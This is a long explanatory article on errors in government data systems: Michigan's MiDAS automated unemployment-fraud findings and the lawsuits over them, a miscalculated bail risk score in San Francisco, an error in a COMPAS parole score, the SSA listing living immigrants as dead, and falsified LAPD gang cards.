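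Judge Alice Batchelder's dissent in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a 2023 appeals ruling available on FindLaw, gives the example of a woman who receives unemployment benefit in January and earns $1,300 in a new job in March. MiDAS averages her earnings to $100 for every week since New Year, so she appears to have hidden income in January. Robodebt used the same averaging over a longer period.

Fraud also requires intent, which MiDAS inferred from a form. The form had a question about whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, followed by "Why do you believe you were entitled to benefits?" with eight answers to choose from.

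| Claimant's response to the second question | Result |
|---|---|
| "I needed the money" | Fraud |
| Somebody else reported or filed for me | Fraud |
| I misunderstood the reporting rules, or made one of three similar mistakes | Overpayment without fraud |
| "Other" | Left the automatic process |
| No reply within 10 days online or 14 by post | Fraud |

Answering "No" to the first question made no difference. The form did not use the word "fraud", and none of the options let a claimant say she had met the conditions for benefits.

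Many people never saw the agency's messages. MiDAS searched up to six years of past claims, so it often sent letters to former claimants' old addresses, or sent vague emails telling them to check an account they no longer used. The agency did not follow up on undelivered letters. According to Batchelder's dissent, the state's Auditor General found that over 90% of calls to the telephone line listed on the fraud notices had gone unanswered.

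The evidence was also worse in older cases. One of the agency's contractors warned in a 2014 report, quoted by Government Technology, that source documents for these cases were "often no longer available". Claimants were no more likely than the agency to have kept them.

Once MiDAS recorded fraud, it issued a demand for repayment of the benefit plus a penalty of four times that amount, or twice that amount for a first offence involving less than $500. Most other states charged penalties of 10% to 15%. Patti Jo Cahoo, whose former employer alleged that she had quit her job, got a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. Interest of 1% a month would have added about $355 in the first month. If a claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the state took their tax refunds, and then part of their wages if the refunds did not cover the debt.

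Staff could carry out most of the steps, but they applied the same decision rules. The agency estimated that only 14.8% of the fraud findings might have been fully automatic, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. The agency later reported that, of the cases it reviewed, a computer program had originally resolved 64%. The two figures probably use different definitions of human involvement, since an employee who only recorded that no form had come back could count as involved.

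### How many fraud findings were wrong

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. That November, the US Department of Labor found that Michigan had broken federal law, partly by using averaged wages and automating decisions about intent. The agency then reviewed its old cases in stages.

| Review | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, decided by computer | 22,427 | 93% |
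| To May 2017, some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final count, decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final count, referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% figure is the best known. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) attributes it to the agency, while Batchelder credits the Auditor General and adds that others have since questioned it. The figure covers less than half of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The final figures, from Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), are better evidence because they cover every case that nobody had appealed. Together they give a reversal rate of about 70%.

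These rates count unsupported fraud findings, which can include cases where the person was not entitled to the benefits. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. Its examiners also overturned every finding that rested only on an unanswered form, whatever the person had done. But the fourfold penalty required intent, so even someone who had been overpaid by mistake had been seriously wronged.

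The role of averaging is clearest in the May 2017 batch. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals to wages averaged over a quarter. That is about 4,950 cases, or a third of those reviewed in the batch, and staff had some involvement in each. The agency kept a fraud finding based on averaged wages only if the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often would not do. Some of these people may have worked while claiming benefits, but the state had no proof.

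### Could the contractors be sued?

Cahoo and four other claimants sued agency officials and three companies, SAS Institute, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, in federal court in 2017. They relied on Section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while acting for a state. They argued that they had been denied due process, which generally requires the government to give people notice and a chance to respond before it takes their property.

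The officials lost their first appeal. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, allowed the due process claim to proceed on the allegation that the state had taken people's benefits and money without a prior hearing. The judges rejected the officials' attempt to blame the software, writing that "MiDAS did not create itself".

By 2021 SAS was out of the case, and the other two companies had asked the judge to dismiss the claims against them without a trial. He refused in the *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. He had already held that companies so closely involved in the state's work could count as acting for the state, so the dispute was mainly about whether these two had caused the harm.

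CSG had advised the agency, managed the project and helped write the tender, which required a system that could decide every type of issue without staff. It had also recommended averaging a claimant's earnings if the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. It believed automation would help change an agency culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. CSG argued that the state had made the decisions. The judge replied that the state had hired CSG for its expertise, so it was foreseeable that the state would follow CSG's advice.

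CSG had proposed averaging as a fallback. It had also told the agency to state on the form that it was investigating fraud and how much money was at stake, advice the agency ignored. A jury might have counted this in CSG's favour, but it might also have asked why an expert had recommended averaging at all. The judge described averaged income as "falsified evidence".

FAST had adapted its commercial software for Michigan, designed the letter templates, trained staff and maintained the system. Witnesses disagreed about whether it had also helped to write the questions. FAST argued that it had followed the state's instructions in good faith. The judge found its case on causation stronger than CSG's, because FAST might have had little control over the policies it programmed. But FAST had agreed that its system would comply with federal and state law, and Michigan law already required designated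 representatives to examine claims, so following the state's instructions was no defence.

The judge dismissed the claim of one plaintiff, Hyon Pak. Pak had received an older form on which the agency stated plainly that it suspected fraud, and staff had decided his case. The other plaintiffs could continue, but only as individuals. The judge had refused in 2020 to let them represent about 67,000 people, because those people had received different notices and suffered different losses.

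In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit ruled by two votes to one that the two remaining officials, Sharon Moffett-Massey and Stephen Geskey, could not be sued. Officials have immunity unless they violate a right that earlier cases have clearly established. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that averaging made no sense and that MiDAS was hard to defend as policy. But evidence gathered since 2019 showed that the four plaintiffs had not lost benefits in the middle of a claim. The state had sent notices and allowed 30 days for an appeal, then taken their money months or years later, and no earlier case had clearly established that this violated their rights.

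Batchelder thought that the harm occurred when MiDAS declared someone guilty and imposed the debt, so an appeal afterwards came too late. Her argument fits the experience of Michelle Davison, who learned of her debt only when the state intercepted her tax refund. The record is less clear for Cahoo, because someone had opened her online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding.

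Private companies don't have this immunity, so the contractors still faced trial after the officials no longer did. In January 2024 they settled with the four claimants for $180,000, an average of $45,000 each. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*, both companies said they would have won, and FAST's lawyer said the plaintiffs had conceded that the company was not responsible. The case established that a contractor can be required to defend such a claim before a jury, but no jury decided whether these two were liable.

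### How the state became liable

A separate group of claimants had sued the state in 2015, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, relying on Michigan's constitution, which also guarantees due process. The Michigan Supreme Court first had to decide whether they had sued in time, and in 2019 it held that the deadline ran from when the state took their money, not from the earlier fraud notice. In *Cahoo*, the same view that the harm occurred when the state took the money weakened the claimants' case, because it meant they had received notice beforehand.

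In July 2022 the court ruled that people could claim money from the state for this violation of their constitutional rights. The *Bauserman* claimants no longer had to show that a particular official had broken clearly established law. Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022). Bridge Michigan reported that more than 3,000 people were expected to share the money, so the average payment would be at most about $6,700 before legal fees.

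### Who paid in each country

| | Australia | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly collected money to be returned | A$751 million | Over $20.8 million |
| Interest and compensation | A$112 million, then A$475 million agreed | $20 million |
| Paid by contractors | Nothing, as the department developed the scheme | $180,000 |
| Outcome for senior officials | Two corruption findings, no criminal referrals | Immunity for the last two in *Cahoo* |

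Taxpayers paid almost the whole cost in both places. In Michigan the contractors paid less than 0.5% of the total, although one had recommended averaging and the other had built it into the software. The state should have paid most of the total, because it had approved the system and collected the money. But a contractor that risks so little has little financial reason to refuse a client who wants a faulty rule.

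The agency may even have made money overall. Batchelder notes that its operating fund grew by $152 million while it used MiDAS, nearly four times what the state later paid in refunds and the *Bauserman* settlement. Some of that growth presumably came from cases of real fraud, because the agency upheld about three in ten of the findings it reviewed.

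## A missing jail term in a bail risk score and a killing in San Francisco

In July 2017 a San Francisco judge released Lamonte Mims, a 19-year-old facing gun charges, after a risk assessment recommended his release. His score was too low because the staff who calculated it had left out an earlier jail term. Five days later Mims and an accomplice robbed Edward French, a 71-year-old photographer, and the accomplice shot him dead.

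The score was for Mims, and French could not have known that it existed. The families and borrowers in the earlier cases had a reason to look for the mistake, but Mims had no reason to report this one because it gained him his freedom.

### The nine factors and their points

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates how an arrested person will behave if a court releases them before trial. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a Texas non-profit now called Arnold Ventures, developed it from about 750,000 past cases and gives it to courts for free. San Francisco adopted it in May 2016, partly so that defendants would not stay in jail only because they could not afford bail.

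The PSA separately predicts whether a person will miss a court hearing, be arrested for a new offence, or be arrested for a new violent offence. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the points for each factor.

| Factor | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Age at arrest | – | 2 if 22 or younger | – |
| 2. Current offence is violent | – | – | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or younger |
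| 3. Another charge was pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 4. Earlier misdemeanour (minor crime) conviction | 1 for any conviction | 1 | 1 for any conviction |
| 5. Earlier felony (serious crime) conviction | Included in factor 4 | 1 | Included in factor 4 |
| 6. Earlier violent convictions | – | 1, or 2 for three or more | 1, or 2 for three or more |
| 7. Missed hearings in the past two years | 2, or 4 for two or more | 1, or 2 for two or more | – |
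| 8. Older missed hearing | 1 | – | – |
| 9. Earlier sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |

Staff add up the points in each column. They convert the first two totals to scores from 1 to 6, and four or more points in the last column produce a "violence flag". In the column for new arrests, zero points give a score of 1. Scores 2 through 5 each cover two point totals, so 7 or 8 points give a 5, and 9 to 13 points give a 6.

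Ray Colton, an invented 20-year-old, is arrested for stealing a phone. He has another charge pending and one felony conviction, for which he was sentenced to 60 days in jail.

| | Jail sentence left out | Jail sentence included |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 2 | 2 |
| Pending charge | 3 | 3 |
| Felony conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier jail sentence | 0 | 2 |
| Total points | 6 | 8 |
| New-arrest score | 4 | 5 |

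Leaving out a jail sentence lowers the new-arrest score by one level for anyone with up to eight other points and doesn't change it for anyone with nine or more. The other two predictions don't use jail sentences, so Colton's missed-hearing score is 3 and he has no violence flag, whether or not the jail sentence is counted.

### How San Francisco turns scores into advice

The judge also receives a recommendation from a grid that San Francisco's courts, sheriff and district attorney drew up with others. Staff find the cell where the missed-hearing score meets the new-arrest score and read off one of four levels.

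| Recommendation | What it means for the defendant |
|---|---|
| No active supervision | Reminders of court dates |
| Minimum supervision | Reminders, and reporting by phone twice a week |
| Assertive case management | Reporting four times a week, at least twice in person |
| Release not recommended | Jail, unless the judge decides otherwise |

Skog and Lacoe point out in *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* (2021) that such grids are policy and do not come from data. They reflect how much risk local officials will accept, so another county could detain people whose scores would get them released in San Francisco.

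The current charge can override the grid. Lum, Boudin and Price (2020) describe the rules in force in 2017 in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*. An arrest for robbery, murder or one of several other serious offences automatically resulted in "release not recommended", as did a violent charge combined with a violence flag. Some other charges, such as arson, raised the recommendation by one level.

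Carrying a gun illegally was not on either list. KTVU's *Twin Peaks killing raises questions on computer program that evaluates inmates* reports that neither this nor being on probation added points. The assessment was designed to exclude both facts, which were among the most worrying about Mims.

### The release of Lamonte Mims

Police arrested Mims on 4 July 2017. He was on probation for breaking into cars at Twin Peaks, a hilltop viewpoint popular with tourists. Staff of the San Francisco Pretrial Diversion Project, a non-profit now called SF Pretrial, completed his PSA under a contract with the sheriff.

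KTVU reported that Mims received a six, which meant release with conditions. According to the station, an earlier jail term in neighbouring San Mateo County should have added two points and changed the advice to no release. The six was presumably his point total rather than his final score, as in Colton's case, because the final score can't go above six.

At the hearing on 11 July, Judge Sharon Reardon asked the prosecutor for his position. He said he had reviewed the assessment and that it "appears to take into consideration all of the materials in my file". He asked only that Mims report at least four times a week at first. Reardon released Mims to assertive case management.

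On the morning of 16 July, French went to Twin Peaks to photograph the city. Surveillance cameras recorded Mims and Fantasy Decuir, who was 20, robbing him at gunpoint. As Mims pulled at the camera bag, Decuir shot French through the heart and a lung. Police found the pair after they robbed two tourists of a camera on 28 July.

Accounts of the scoring mistake differ. The district attorney's office said that staff had failed to enter the earlier jail term, according to Wired's *When Government Rules by Software, Citizens Are Left in the Dark* (2017). ABC7 News reported that the answer to the ninth question should have been "yes", not "no", because Mims had served three months for violating probation on a burglary conviction in San Mateo. But Nancy Rubin, the head of the non-profit, said that someone had miscalculated the number of days Mims had spent in jail, according to KPBS's *Did A Bail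 Reform Algorithm Contribute To This San Francisco Man's Murder?*, an NPR report from the same month.

These accounts may describe the same mistake. The ninth question has a yes-or-no answer, but that answer depends on the length of a past sentence. Arizona Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) tells staff to answer "yes" only if a court imposed a single sentence of at least 14 days. A 20-day sentence counts even if the person left after 10 days, while two 10-day sentences imposed together do not. Jail ordered for breaking probation counts, but a suspended sentence that never took effect does not. If San Francisco had similar rules in 2017, an employee who misread the length of Mims's sentence would have ticked "no".

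Rubin's response fits this explanation. She promised the court she would retrain her staff in "the various ways sentences to jail may appear on RAP sheets" (criminal records). A much later article in The Voice of San Francisco, an outlet strongly critical of the non-profit, instead blames computer systems that could not share records between counties, a problem retraining would not have fixed.

### What the error changed and what it may have caused

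ABC7 News reported that the non-profit told the judges in a letter that a correct assessment would not have recommended release.

The error probably changed the judge's decision too, but this is less certain. Skog and Lacoe found that when the assessment advised against release, San Francisco judges held 73% of defendants and released the other 27% by their first arraignment, the hearing at which a court reads out the charges. Those figures come from other defendants, some of whom probably faced lesser charges than Mims. A different recommendation might also have led the prosecutor to oppose release. Reardon could then have kept Mims in jail or set bail, which Mims might or might not have been able to pay.

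If Mims had been in jail on 16 July, he could not have robbed French. But Decuir fired the shot, and nobody can know whether she would have gone to Twin Peaks without him. French would probably have lived, but this depends on what two other people would have done.

The correct score would not have predicted the killing either. The missing jail term affects only the estimated chance of a new arrest for any offence, not the violence flag. A correct assessment would have put Mims in a group that police rearrest more often, but mostly for crimes far less serious than a killing.

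The criminal case took seven years. In May 2023, one jury could not agree on the murder charges, according to SF Public Safety News. A second jury convicted both defendants of first-degree murder in September 2024, and that December a judge sentenced them to life in prison without parole. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Fantasy Decuir and Lamonte Mims Sentenced to Life* describes the evidence from the trial.

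### Who could have caught the mistake

SF Pretrial had the first chance to prevent the error, since its staff filled in the form. Rubin admitted that they had got it wrong. She also told KTVU that judges never receive the assessment alone, but in a larger packet that includes the criminal record. This is a reasonable point about the judge's duties, but a score is meant to save a busy court from working through that record itself.

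The prosecutor could have checked the ninth answer against the record in about a minute. A spokesman for the district attorney later told NPR that the calculations "have not been done accurately on many occasions". If prosecutors already suspected this in July, they had good reason to check the form in a gun case. The same office, as quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Victim's Sister Blames Judge for Releasing Suspect*, attributed the miscalculation to the agency that produces the score and did not mention that its own prosecutor had accepted the score.

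Reardon made the decision and was free to reject the advice. French's sister, Lorrie French, called Reardon "as responsible for my brother's death as the people that murdered him". The court declined to comment. French's partner, Brian Higginbotham, told The Voice of San Francisco that Reardon had said at the hearing that Mims was dangerous. If this second-hand account is right, she released him even though she thought he was dangerous.

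Eric Siddall, a Los Angeles prosecutor, argued that judges find it hard to contradict such tools because the advice is "couched in science" and they don't want to look capricious. But San Francisco judges contradict the assessment fairly often, which is some evidence against his view. By the first arraignment, they had not released 30% of the people it recommended releasing. Judges can only correct an error in the form if they notice it, though, and the form in this case looked complete.

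Sheriff Vicki Hennessy, whose office had hired the non-profit, called a meeting of all the agencies involved. The Arnold foundation argued that the bail industry was exploiting a tragedy to protect a profitable and unjust system. Jeff Adachi, San Francisco's elected public defender, thought the tool was imperfect but better than money bail, under which a richer man with the same guns could have bought his release. They may well be right about bail, but that doesn't excuse filling in the form incorrectly.

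The foundation had no part in completing the form. Its contract with the court forbade disclosing information about the tool, and Wired reported that the court had kept this clause even though the foundation no longer insisted on it. But the foundation had already published the factors and formulas. Anyone with both the form and the criminal record could see the mistake.

Most of the responsibility for the false score therefore lies with SF Pretrial, and some with the sheriff for not checking its work. The judge and the prosecutor share responsibility for the release, because they had the record and knew about the guns. None of them is known to have faced a legal penalty, and American judges generally cannot be sued for damages over their rulings.

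In September 2017 San Francisco added gun possession by people barred from owning guns, such as convicted felons, to the charges that automatically produce "release not recommended". Had that rule been in place in July, the assessment would have advised against releasing Mims even with the jail term missing. The new rule also applies to people who pose little danger, but it doesn't depend on anyone reading an old jail sentence correctly.

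California law has since given past jail terms less weight in detention decisions. Under the *Kowalczyk* ruling, a judge must find a risk of serious harm to others before detaining someone, as Solinsky Duryea (2026) reports. On 1 September 2026, Judge Dawn Payne told a San Francisco defendant that she would previously have held him because of his record, but released him with electronic monitoring. An earlier jail term for burglary would now be a weak reason to detain a defendant like Mims, and the guns would be a stronger one.

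### A mother's lawsuit against the tool's author

In New Jersey, which also uses the PSA, June Rodgers tried to hold the Arnold foundation liable for the death of her son Christian. He was murdered, allegedly by a man whom a state court had released days earlier. She relied on New Jersey's Products Liability Act, which makes even careful manufacturers and sellers pay for the harm caused by certain defective products.

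The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, rejected her claim in *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020). The act does not define "product", so Judge Krause used the definition in the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. That definition covers physical goods distributed commercially and other things whose distribution and use are similar enough.

Krause held that the PSA did not meet this definition for two reasons. The foundation did not distribute it commercially, which Rodgers did not contest on appeal. The PSA is also a formula, which the court classed with information, guidance and ideas. Strict liability for spreading ideas would also raise serious constitutional free speech problems.

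The second ground is easier to dispute. A court using the PSA enters facts and gets a number, much as a nurse does with a blood-pressure monitor, rather than reading it like a book of advice. The European Union's new liability rules also treat software as a product. But Rodgers argued mainly that the tool's defects had undermined the release system, and the court replied that the act applies only to products, however much harm something else may cause.

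The court marked the decision as not precedential, so it does not bind later cases. The court also did not decide whether the tool's causal link to the death was close enough for liability, though the lower court had thought Rodgers failed on this point too.

Rodgers claimed that the tool itself was defective, so the ruling did not depend on false data. That claim would be harder to make about French's death, because the formula would have given the right score if staff had entered the jail term. His family could at most have argued that a tool is badly designed if one wrong tick can change its advice and nothing prompts anyone to check.

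### A wrong answer that counted against a prisoner

The same kind of error can keep someone in prison. In 2016 New York's parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler attributes the refusal to a high risk score from the commercial program COMPAS in her New York Times opinion article *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017). In Washington Monthly (2017) she explains that the prison official who completed the assessment wrongly ticked "yes" instead of "no" on one question.

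Rodríguez found the error but could not get it corrected. The company that makes COMPAS treats the weight of each answer as a trade secret. Colton's lawyer could look up the PSA's published points and show that his jail term adds two points and raises his score from 4 to 5. Rodríguez could not do this calculation, and officials could treat the wrong answer as one that might not have mattered. Wexler writes in Washington Monthly that Rodríguez found a way to show that the error did matter, but according to her opinion article he still could not explain its effect or persuade anybody to correct it.

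He went back to the board in 2017 with the same faulty score and had to argue for parole in spite of it. The board agreed, and he left prison in mid-May. This makes it harder to say how much the score had harmed him. The same score had supposedly kept him in prison a year earlier, so other considerations must have influenced at least one of the two decisions.

Companies have an interest in stopping rivals from copying their formulas. The Arnold foundation gave a similar reason for its confidentiality clause. But a company could recalculate one prisoner's score with one answer changed and reveal almost nothing that a competitor could use. Wexler reports that developers often refuse to disclose details even under a court order that would keep them confidential.

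### Charges that did not lead to a conviction

A risk assessment can also treat an accusation as an established fact. When police bring someone to jail in San Francisco, they choose the charges, and nobody reviews that choice before staff complete the PSA. The district attorney takes about two days to decide which charges to pursue. The assessment uses the police's charges because waiting would keep everyone in jail for those two days, including people a judge would release at once.

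Suppose a man has a missed-hearing score of 2 and a new-arrest score of 3. The San Francisco grid recommends releasing him with only court reminders. But if police book him for robbery, the override for serious charges changes this to "release not recommended". The prosecutor may reduce the charge to theft two days later, but the judge may already have seen the stricter recommendation.

Lum and colleagues measured how often this happened. They collected assessments of the public defender's clients from mid-2016 to mid-2017, linked 1,916 of them to court records, and wrote a program that applied San Francisco's rules. The program's recommendations matched those on the original forms 97.4% of the time. For the roughly 1,700 cases in which every charge had been resolved, they ran the program once with the police's charges and once with only the charges that ended in a conviction.

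| Share of cases with | Police charges | Convictions only |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic "release not recommended" | 29.4% | 8.7% |
| A charge or flag that raises the advice one level | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| A violence flag | 20.2% | 9.3% |

In 27.4% of cases, police charges produced a stricter recommendation than the convictions alone would have. The share was almost the same for Black defendants (27.2%) as for others (27.5%), although unproven charges triggered the automatic exclusion more often for Black defendants. But a larger share of Black defendants already had scores high enough for one of the two strictest levels, where an extra charge could make little or no difference to the recommendation.

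Police did not necessarily charge 27.4% of the defendants falsely. Some people commit a crime that a prosecutor cannot prove. Others plead guilty in a different case as part of a deal, and the study counted their original charges as unproven. Lum and colleagues repeated the analysis without the people who took such deals and got lower figures but a similar pattern. The 27.4% figure could also understate false charges, because an inflated charge can push someone into pleading guilty to more than they did.

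The sample was fairly small and included only the public defender's clients, and one of the three researchers, Chesa Boudin, worked for that office. The study also covers only the recommendations, so it doesn't measure how many people stayed in jail because of an unproven charge. Even so, it is good evidence that San Francisco's recommendations depended heavily on facts that nobody had yet tested. Unlike Mims's form, which made him look safer than he was, these charges probably made hundreds of people look more dangerous.

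### What the 2026 review found

The sheriff's office did not begin formally evaluating SF Pretrial's work until 2025, eight years after French's death. The city's budget analyst reported on 27 May 2026 that the office's staff had checked 22 assessments and found them 98% accurate, against a target of 85%.

The staff probably counted individual answers to get the 98% figure, not forms without a mistake. With 22 forms, one form with an error would give 95%, and none would give 100%. Nine factors on each form make 198 answers, so 98% accuracy would mean about four wrong ones. If each was on a different form, 18% of the forms contained an error. Many such errors would not change the recommendation, but the missing jail term in Mims's assessment was also only one wrong answer out of nine.

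The city's court criticised the review for a different reason, its small sample. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Response to San Francisco Pretrials’ (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026) notes that the sample covered only 0.27% of the 8,134 assessments SF Pretrial completed in 2025, and puts the margin of error at 20 to 21 percentage points. That margin is too wide for a result near 98%, because it assumes that accuracy could be close to 50%. But the sample was certainly too small. Even if all 22 forms had been perfect, as many as one in eight of the rest could plausibly have contained a mistake.

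SF Pretrial replied that it had exceeded the city's benchmark, according to Mission Local (2026). The court wants to end the partnership and give the work to the city's probation department, mainly because, it says, the non-profit has not supplied enough information about its finances and results. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2026), the city's legislature, has authorised the sheriff to keep SF Pretrial for three more years at a cost of up to $22.5 million.

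A better check would take little effort, whoever does it. The court suggests sampling 300 to 400 forms, or about one a day, for a margin of error of five points.

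## False entries made on purpose

The false entries in this section were made on purpose, or allegedly so, unlike the mistake by the staff who scored Lamonte Mims. In April 2025 the US Social Security Administration (SSA) recorded 6,231 living immigrants as dead, on the same day that another department was writing to them about their immigration status. Five years earlier, prosecutors in Los Angeles had accused six police officers of inventing gang memberships on interview cards. In both cases, other organisations relied on the classifications in a government database when making their own decisions.

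### How a death entry spreads

The SSA's main database, Numident, has a record for everyone who has applied for a Social Security number, and each record has a field for the date of death. When staff fill in that field, the system copies the entry overnight to the Death Master File. The SSA gives a public version of this file to the Commerce Department, which sells it to banks, credit companies and other agencies, according to American Banker's *Changes to Social Security death list will affect banks*.

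A bank that finds a customer's number in the file infers that the customer has died and that anyone still using the account may be an impostor. This is nearly always right, so freezing the account is sensible, but it does serious harm if the customer is alive. Jeremiah Schofield, a senior SSA official until October 2025, described that harm in a sworn declaration that two Democratic senators, Blumenthal and Warren (2026), published in part. He said that banks freeze the person's accounts and credit cards, benefits stop, and the person can't legally work.

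The White House began calling the list the "Ineligible Master File", but nothing in it separated the immigrants from people who had actually died, as Latin Times' *6,300 Latino Immigrants Listed as ‘Dead’ by Trump Administration* (2025) points out. The immigrants all had the same date of death, 8 March 2025. Someone studying the whole file might have noticed the shared date, but a bank looking up one customer would have seen an ordinary death record.

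### Who ordered the entries

On 7 April 2025 Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, asked Leland Dudek, acting commissioner of the Social Security Administration (SSA), to stop "convicted criminals" and "suspected terrorists" without legal status from using Social Security numbers. In her memos, she asked for "all measures consistent with law" and did not mention death records. Her department sent its list of people the next morning. According to the covering email, which the SSA (2025) later released, they had been in the country on parole, a temporary permission to stay, which the government had just ended "with written notice to each of them".

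Schofield's office refused to enter the deaths. SSA rules require proof, such as a death certificate or a funeral director's statement, and an agency lawyer confirmed that entering deaths without proof would be illegal. The chief information officer, Scott Coulter, then had his own staff do it. Coulter had come to the SSA with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk. His staff wanted several days to check the list, but he told them that the White House was calling and that the dates had to go in that day. They finished by the next morning and flagged about 40 records in which the name and birth date did not match the Social Security number. They were checking for records matched to the wrong person, but even a correct match would produce a false entry.

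These details come from Schofield and anonymous colleagues, but the agency has confirmed the main facts. It told its internal watchdog, the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2025), that it had added the 6,231 people to its death records at Dudek's direction.

That spring the SSA also added death dates to most of roughly three million records of people who would have been older than about 115. Those dates were invented too, but a wrong date of death hurts hardly anyone when the person is already dead, as these people almost certainly were. Staff had also first removed cases where they saw a risk of cutting off a living person or a surviving spouse.

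### The government's defence

Officials said the immigrants were on the terrorist watch list or had FBI criminal records, but they gave no evidence, according to KSL NewsRadio's *What we know about the Social Security Administration*. The immigrants included a 13-year-old, a 14-year-old and at least one person in their 80s. SSA staff who looked up some of the youngest found no sign of crimes or contact with the police. Noem's memo was about convicted criminals, but an FBI record can come from an arrest that never led to a conviction.

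The government's better argument was that the immigrants' parole had ended. Someone who loses permission to stay generally loses permission to work, and an agency may reasonably warn employers of that, but the government could have done so truthfully. When a much longer list arrived that spring, Schofield's colleagues suggested a "special indicator", a code that flags a problem to anyone checking a number. The SSA adopted such a code in June for the same 6,231 people.

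The entries would also have saved little public money. A White House official said that about 1,000 of the people listed received Medicaid, the public health insurance for the poor, 41 received unemployment benefit and 22 had student loans. At least five in six therefore had none of these, and for them the listing mainly threatened their jobs and bank accounts.

That may have been the purpose. Weissert and Hussein (2025), in *Social Security is classifying more than 6,000 living immigrants as dead*, reported at the time that the aim was to make people leave the country. Schofield says that in May 2025 he heard Jon Koval, a DOGE member who had moved to Homeland Security, explain over speakerphone why the department wanted people on the second list marked as dead. Either their lives would be ruined and they would "self-deport", or they would go to a Social Security office to prove they were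 alive and immigration officers would detain them. This is one man's account, though he gave it under oath and says two colleagues were in the room.

### What happened to the people listed

By 18 April nearly three dozen of the immigrants, about one in 180, had gone to an SSA office and been reinstated, according to a timeline in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead*. Anyone the SSA has wrongly recorded as dead must appear in person and may wait weeks for an appointment. They can normally get a notice of the error to show to banks, but American Banker did not expect the SSA to issue these notices to the immigrants.

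The SSA removed the death entries in early June 2025, about two months after adding them. From 23 June, the new indicator marked the same Social Security numbers as belonging to people without current immigration status, and staff had instructions to refer anyone who asked to a Homeland Security app. A bank that checked one of these numbers could still get a warning.

The second list had reached the SSA in late April and named 2.7 million people. A colleague of Schofield's drew a random sample of 25. None was dead, and only two seemed to need further checks on their immigration status. Most of the others were citizens or permanent residents. The sample is small, but it suggests that at least about three-quarters of the people on the list, or two million, were in the country legally.

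Schofield refused to process the list, and as far as he knew, nobody else had processed it by October 2025. In June 2026 the new commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told Congress that the agency had not added living people to the file "from the day I've been here" and had no plans to, according to FedScoop's *SSA hasn’t marked living people as dead in database, commissioner says* (2026). His answer does not cover the April entries, which Dudek had ordered.

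No court is known to have ruled on whether those entries were legal. The closest lawsuits concerned access to data. In March 2025 a federal judge in Maryland temporarily barred DOGE from SSA records that identify people. Schofield's lawyers argue that the death entries broke this order, though Coulter had formally become an SSA employee by then. The Supreme Court suspended the later version of the order in June 2025. *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship* (Swenson and Hussein, 2026) reports that the judge who blocked the SAVE citizenship checks found that the agencies "knew" they were violating privacy law. The Supreme Court later let the checks resume.

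The inspector general decided not to audit the April entries. Her office is reviewing wrongly recorded deaths, but only those from 2020 to 2024. In October 2026 the SSA announced that it had corrected nearly 50 million Social Security number records to prevent fraud (Fox Business, *Social Security corrects nearly 50 million records in largest SSN cleanup*, 2026). At least one group has raised concerns about that work (Robles, *SSA ‘corrects’ millions of Social Security Number database files*, 2026).

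### Invented gang members in Los Angeles

When Los Angeles police officers stop and question someone, they fill in a card, which can record that the person admitted belonging to a gang. The department used these cards to enter people in CalGang, a statewide database of suspected gang members and their associates. An entry requires reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in a gang's crimes, so it is a prediction, and an admission strongly supports it.

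In early 2019 a woman in Van Nuys, Los Angeles, received a letter saying that the police had identified her son as a gang member. She complained at a nearby station, where a supervisor watched the officer's body-camera video and found that the card on her son was inaccurate. The department removed him from the database and began an investigation. According to *Three LAPD Officers Charged With Conspiracy, Falsifying Information* (Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office, 2020), some cards recorded an admission of gang membership when video showed that the person had denied it or that officers had never asked.

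Prosecutors charged six officers in 2020, all from the Metropolitan Division, an elite unit. Only one case ended in a conviction.

| Officers | Accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Braxton Shaw | 43 false cards | Pleaded no contest to six felony counts in July 2024 |
| Two charged with Shaw | Nine false cards between them | Case dismissed in April 2022, after prosecutors cited new evidence |
| Three charged later | One or two counts each | Judge found too little evidence for a trial in February 2022 |

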